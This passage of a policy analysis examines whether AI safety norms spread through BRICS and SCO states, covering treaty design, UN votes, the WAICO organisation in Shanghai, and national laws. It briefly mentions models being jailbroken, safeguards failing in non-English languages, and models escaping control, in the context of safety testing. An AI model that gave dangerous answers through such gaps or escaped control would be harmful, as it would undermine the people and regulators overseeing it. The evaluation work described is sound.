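Five conditions account for most of the consent and refusal in these treaties. The limits proposed for AI meet them to very different degrees:

| Condition | Compute cap | Licensing | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state gives up little, or has a substitute | Yes for most members if the cap is high, no for China | Yes, if most models pass | Yes for criminal misuse, less so for profitable capabilities |
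| It gets something it values | Chips or access to models, if suppliers keep their word | Trained testers | Protection from others' systems |
| Unequal duties depend on a measurable fact and can end | No, if the cap freezes present stocks of chips | Yes, if tests depend on capability | The duties are equal |
| Inspectors are international and the host can protect secrets | Difficult | Easier, since national regulators do most of the work | Easy for released models only |
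| The main rival also accepts | Essential for China and the United States | Helpful | Essential for military uses |

Rivalry between countries is the biggest obstacle to a compute cap, and the rule for entry into force could make it worse. If the treaty named the countries that must ratify, each would have a veto, as in the nuclear test ban treaty. The Kyoto Protocol's method, which required ratifying countries to account for a minimum share of emissions, would favour the United States if applied to new AI compute. The United States has about 72% of that compute and China 10%, so any threshold above 28% would give the United States a veto, while China would have one only if the threshold were above 90%. It would be simpler to require ratification by both countries and a modest number of others. Smaller members of the blocs would lose their individual vetoes, as they would under any workable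 rule.

For licensing, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Each party passes its own law and sets up a national authority, all use the same lists of chemicals, and the OPCW checks what they declare. An AI agreement could leave licences to national regulators but require common tests for hacking or biological misuse, with an international body auditing the regulators. That would respect the blocs' insistence on national rules. But the convention does not oblige a government to admit a product because another regulator has approved it, so a country without testers would still need some from elsewhere.

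Red lines on misuse could follow the convention's definition of a chemical weapon. It covers any toxic chemical unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity, so it covers newly invented poisons automatically. Like the SCO's wording on deliberate misuse of AI, this approach depends on purpose and would miss a model that escapes control. Negotiators would have to define a red line on loss of control by what the model can do.

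Outsiders can test open-weight models, unlike warheads, without entering the developer's country, much as scientists detected CFC-11 in the air. This check would miss models that a company keeps for internal use, and the leading developers all have some. The blocs' governments would therefore find a ban on releasing a dangerous capability much easier to accept than a ban on building one, which would require inspections inside their data centres.

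## Have safety norms spread through these blocs?

Members of the two blocs have already carried one idea, state control over information, from a regional agreement into UN texts. On AI, however, the record so far is limited to UN votes, a new organisation in Shanghai and a few national laws. Development claims and sovereignty language have spread widely. Duties to test models or to refuse dangerous releases have reached some of the same governments, but mostly from London, Seoul and Brussels.

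### The code of conduct for information security

In 2009 the SCO governments signed an agreement on "international information security" that listed the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and culture as one of the threats. Two years later China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft code of conduct built on similar ideas. States that adopted it would promise not to use networks for hostile acts, and to help curb information that incites terrorism, separatism or extremism. They would also affirm that internet policy is each state's sovereign right.

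In January 2015, all six SCO members at the time submitted a revised version that added a promise not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs. The General Assembly never voted on either version, but some of the ideas appeared in texts that Western governments accepted.

In 2013 a UN group of experts from fifteen governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that state sovereignty applies to conduct online and to network infrastructure on a state's territory. In the same report they agreed that international law applies to both, as Western governments had wanted. Two years later a larger group listed eleven voluntary norms. Some concern safety, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime and not attacking its computer emergency teams. The United States had campaigned for several of these, so the safety norms came largely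 from outside the SCO.

In 2018 Russia then won a vote, 119 to 46 with 14 abstentions, to open the talks to every UN member. Those talks ended in 2025 with an agreement to set up a permanent "Global Mechanism". China presented a position paper there in July 2026 that again promoted "cyber sovereignty", according to Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

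The SCO deserves only part of the credit for this. Sovereignty has been in the UN Charter since 1945, and Russia began sponsoring resolutions on information security in 1998, three years before the SCO existed. The SCO added co-sponsors and wording they had already agreed on. Getting from the first draft code to a permanent UN forum also took fourteen years. At that pace, a safety norm proposed in Shanghai or New Delhi now would not reach the same stage until 2040.

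### Russia's treaty with Europe's contents

The UN Convention against Cybercrime went further, because it is a binding treaty. Russia proposed it as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty, which Russia refused to join. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations, over the objections of the United States and the European Union.

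Russia's 2021 draft would have criminalised some kinds of online speech, including extremist content, but negotiators left those offences out. The Budapest Convention already covered most of the crimes in the final text, such as illegal access to computers, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Near the end of the talks, Iran tried to delete a human rights safeguard and lost by 102 votes to 23. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. At the signing ceremony in Hanoi the following October, Britain and the European Union signed alongside China and Russia, while India and the United States did not.

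The convention's article protecting sovereignty may not have come from the SCO code, since earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption have one too. Critics have a stronger case against the rules on electronic evidence, which let governments ask one another for data on any offence punishable by at least four years in prison. Some governments punish criticism of their leaders that severely.

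Members of the blocs therefore got the negotiating forum they wanted, but lost much of the argument over what to prohibit. That is a fairly hopeful precedent for a red line on AI misuse. Russia started the treaty and Western governments at first opposed it, but most of them could accept the final definitions. The process took five years even though negotiators had an existing European treaty to copy, and there is no equivalent text on self-replicating models.

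### Two resolutions without a vote

The General Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, and China led the second, in July, which had more than 140. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so there is no record of any country voting against them.

The contents of the two resolutions are more informative. The American resolution encouraged testing and risk assessment before deployment, and called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It described precautions more specifically than the BRICS leaders' statement from Rio did a year later. The Chinese resolution dealt with training, technology transfer and a "non-discriminatory" environment for business. Both resolutions are non-binding and apply only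 to civilian AI.

Every member of BRICS and the SCO has therefore allowed the UN to adopt a norm of testing AI before deployment. Since then, their leaders have repeated the demands in the Chinese text much more often than the precautions in the American one.

### Members vote in different directions on weapons

Votes on military AI are a better guide to whether the blocs act together, because governments have to take a side. Every year since 2023, Austria and a group of co-sponsors have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated.

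| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Bloc members against | Bloc members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Russia | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, Russia | China, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Russia | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
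| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Russia | Belarus, Iran, Saudi Arabia |

These are the final counts in the full Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports the rise in support between the first two years. Mali also voted against the 2023 text. Niger joined it in voting against at the earlier committee stage, where the count was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In 2024, North Korea joined Belarus and Russia in voting against.

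In 2025 the other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI. The United States had voted in favour a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration.

Neither bloc voted as one in any year. Russia opposed all three texts on autonomous weapons, China abstained on all three, and Brazil and Kazakhstan were among the main co-sponsors of the 2025 text. India first voted against, then abstained, and in 2025 did neither. Kazakhstan is the most telling case because it belongs to the SCO with Russia and China, yet evidently felt free to work against Russia's position in public.

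The same divisions appear in the expert talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments decide by consensus. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Russia, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons, which other governments feared would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and engage a target by themselves. Pakistan argued that international humanitarian law already requires "human control and judgment", a phrase India had reservations about. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 governments, including Kazakhstan and Pakistan, that were ready to move towards negotiations.

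In 2025 the General Assembly came close to setting a red line when it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia was the only member of either bloc to vote against, and it did so with three Western nuclear powers. Possession of nuclear weapons explains the opposition far better than membership of BRICS or the SCO.

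If a norm of human control has spread through these votes, it did so through the work of a cross-regional coalition led by Austria, Mexico and a few others, with help from campaigners and the Red Cross. Some bloc members pushed for the norm and others resisted it. The resolutions are also modest. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons encourages governments to keep talking and finish drafting elements for a possible instrument.

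China's abstentions fit a position it took in 2018, when it said it could support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. China might likewise accept limits on releasing frontier models but not on training them.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) includes a photograph of Brazil's minister for public-service management, Esther Dweck, at the ceremony. Eight more governments, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*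 (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

The agreement is the first treaty on AI to come from this group of states, so it is the best place to look for a safety duty. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. Under Article 2, as Magliveras (2026) summarises it, the organisation has four purposes:

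- to develop AI with a human-centred approach and make it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development;
- to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries;
- to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

Under Article 3, the organisation is to match suppliers of AI with governments that want it, build capacity, coordinate rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN. It deals only with civilian AI.

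The fourth purpose is the only one about safety, and Magliveras describes nothing that would put it into effect, such as inspectors, penalties, a list of dangerous capabilities or a duty on members to test models. The obligation he does identify is to pay the annual contribution. Governments do not have to meet any safety standard to join, since membership is open to every state and the organisation's Council approves applications.

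The fourth purpose puts an American safety slogan into the founding treaty of a Chinese-led organisation. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in the titles of the American-led UN resolution and of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. "Non-discriminatory", in the second purpose, echoes China's own resolution, and the organisation has several functions that would put that purpose into practice.

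Members of the Council first seek consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, which would be 26 if there were 38 members. If only 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision, fewer than half the membership. China, Russia and Brazil have therefore signed a treaty on AI under which other governments could outvote them. That weakens the idea that members of the blocs will always insist on consensus, though they may have accepted the rule because the organisation has so little power over them.

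Magliveras thinks the organisation could in theory produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN negotiators could then hardly ignore them. But the organisation does not yet exist in law. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Magliveras worries about so low a threshold because, with only three members, two governments would form a quorum. China was the first to ratify. Lawmakers in Beijing voted for the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

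### Who joined and what China offered them

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members of WAICO. They include thirteen of the seventeen full members of BRICS and the SCO. The other four are Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, of which only India is a full SCO member.

Before the SCO's Tianjin summit in 2025, Indian officials were ready to welcome the bloc's language on AI cooperation but did not intend to join China's organisation, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*, which cited the Economic Times. They wanted to preserve India's strategic autonomy and promote its own summit. An opinion piece in The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, criticised India's decision to stay out as a "self-imposed absence". Ludovika, a Hungarian university's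 website, noted that the United States, the EU states, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand also stayed out.

Eighteen of the 37 are not members, partners or observers of either bloc. They include Kenya, Senegal, Algeria, Zambia, Serbia and Georgia. If the Council adopted a testing standard, it would reach these countries, which have no seat in the G20 either. Few of them have anyone who can test a frontier model. But China could achieve most of this reach without the blocs. It proposed the organisation in its own name three weeks after the Rio summit, and its diplomats collected the signatures.

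Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including BRICS and the SCO, and give 30 countries access to an AI system for severe-weather warnings. Spread over about 130 developing countries, 5,000 places come to roughly eight per country per year. That is enough to staff a small testing office within two or three years if the courses teach testing, but the announcement described them only as "AI training and seminar programs".

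None of the promised programmes has safety as its stated purpose, although Xi called at the same conference for AI to stay secure and controllable. The weather system will probably save lives, but it is unrelated to frontier AI.

Outside experts disagree about what members will pick up. Caster expects training, standards and personal networks to make China's approach to information control seem normal, so that officials defend it in other forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, thinks the organisation mostly puts a common label on projects that China already ran with individual countries, so it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a source of norms. She thinks any norms would spread through the Chinese models and infrastructure that governments install.

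Blablová's mechanism is the more plausible of the two for safety, though it could weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model also takes on that model's safeguards. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden answers, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO pressed Chinese developers to fix that, users in dozens of countries would benefit without new national laws. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European industry, leaves open whether WAICO will develop genuine pluralism or simply adopt Chinese standards.

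The rest of the bargain is access to AI. According to Blablová, the organisation is attractive because it might supply AI capabilities, and Washington's abrupt policy changes make Beijing look like the steadier partner.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the declaration at the first summit.

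At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. That wording includes accidents and loss of control, while the SCO leaders' phrase at Bishkek covers only deliberate misuse. China signed both texts. Brazil, China and India also nominated experts to advise on the international scientific report on AI safety that came out of Bletchley. The six governments accepted a description of frontier risk at a British-hosted summit more than a year and a half before the BRICS leaders wrote anything comparable, and the leaders' text in Rio was milder.

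The New Delhi declaration received about three times as many endorsements, including those of the United States and China, but was less demanding. It focused on affordable access, skills and the use of AI in public services. Its main safety measure was a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice open to anyone.

India, as host, had a lot to do with this shift, and the declaration is probably the clearest success anywhere for the development-first framing. But the declaration was not the work of BRICS. The previous summit, in Paris, had already moved towards investment and opportunity, and the American government was by then hostile to anything resembling regulation. A text about access and voluntary tools suited India, China and the United States for different reasons.

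The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members include India and Brazil but not China or Russia, also met in New Delhi that week. It met on 20 February to promote AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). GPAI's work is based on principles that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. A few weeks later, six years before the Rio statement, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, with the approval of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The principles are voluntary, but under them developers should make systems robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.

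### What the UN dialogue can agree

The UN has now set up the two bodies that the BRICS leaders promised in Rio to work towards. The General Assembly adopted their terms in August 2025 without a vote. The scientific panel has 40 members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI but may not prescribe policy. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss cooperation and share good practice. Neither body covers military AI.

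In February 2026, 117 governments, including China and Russia, voted in the Assembly to appoint the panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. On this occasion, the blocs' members supported the only UN body whose job is to describe AI risk.

At the first full session of the Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, speakers from developing countries asked for a role in decisions and for help evaluating models and setting standards. The request for help is encouraging, because a government that wants to be able to audit models already accepts that they should be audited. However, the session could not produce a limit, because its terms provide for a summary by the co-chairs and no negotiated commitments. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation, and he sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty on AI.

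Days after the Geneva session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The BRICS leaders have raised the same objection since Rio, and a universal agreement would answer it with or without strong safety duties.

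### Laws at home

A norm that had really taken hold would show up in national law. Four members outside China have gone far enough to compare:

| State | Main measure | Closest thing to a frontier safety duty | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must document tests before release | European Union |
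| India | Guidelines of November 2025, with a safety institute announced that January | None that is binding | Existing Indian law, and safety institutes abroad |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force since January 2026 | General duties to manage risk | European Union |
| South Africa | Policy framework of August 2024 | None | No single model |

Kazakhstan is the strongest counterexample to the view that the blocs spread rules. It belongs to the SCO, is a BRICS partner, borders both China and Russia, and helped found WAICO. Yet its AI law sorts systems by risk and bans practices such as manipulating people's behaviour, scoring citizens on their social conduct and reading emotions without consent. The European Union's AI Act has a very similar list of bans. Kazakh lawmakers presumably looked for a finished statute to adapt, and the European one was the most complete available when they began.

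Brazil's bill also follows the European approach, banning some uses, requiring an assessment for "high-risk" ones, and setting separate provisions for general-purpose models. The version the Senate passed would require developers to test the most powerful models for foreseeable risks and record the results before putting them on the market. That would be the closest thing to a frontier safety duty in any bloc member except China. Brazil chaired BRICS during the year after the vote, but its diplomats did not get a comparable duty into the Rio statement and may not have tried to.

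India has no AI statute, and South Africa's framework sets out aims but places no obligations on developers. Both governments emphasise growth, as do the BRICS statements they sign, but they did so before BRICS said anything about AI.

Some developers in member states have gone further than their governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which built Falcon 180B, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as did the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have few ways to check whether developers keep them. Even so, they are the most demanding safety norm to have reached developers in several member states. Britain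 and South Korea, which belong to neither bloc, organised them.

### The network of safety institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None belongs to BRICS or the SCO. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, but they have kept working on how to measure what advanced models can do.

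In one joint exercise, institutes tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Telugu, which are spoken mainly in China, Iran and southern India. The results matter to those countries because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. Neither BRICS nor the SCO has run a comparable exercise, although their members are home to most speakers of all three languages and China has a government-backed counterpart to the institutes.

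India has the most obvious route into such work because its institute links universities and research centres, and its government already belongs to GPAI. China would find it harder to join, because the network's larger members regard it as a rival and would hesitate to share tests that reveal how to draw dangerous answers out of a model. Chinese and Western scientists exchange views at conferences and in joint statements, but this involves much less cooperation than running the same test on the same model.

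Kenya belongs to neither bloc, but it helped found both the network and WAICO, and it took part in the testing exercise, which included Kiswahili. If Kenyan officials proposed in Shanghai that WAICO's training courses teach those tests, other members would find it hard to dismiss the idea as a Western imposition, and no single government could veto it.
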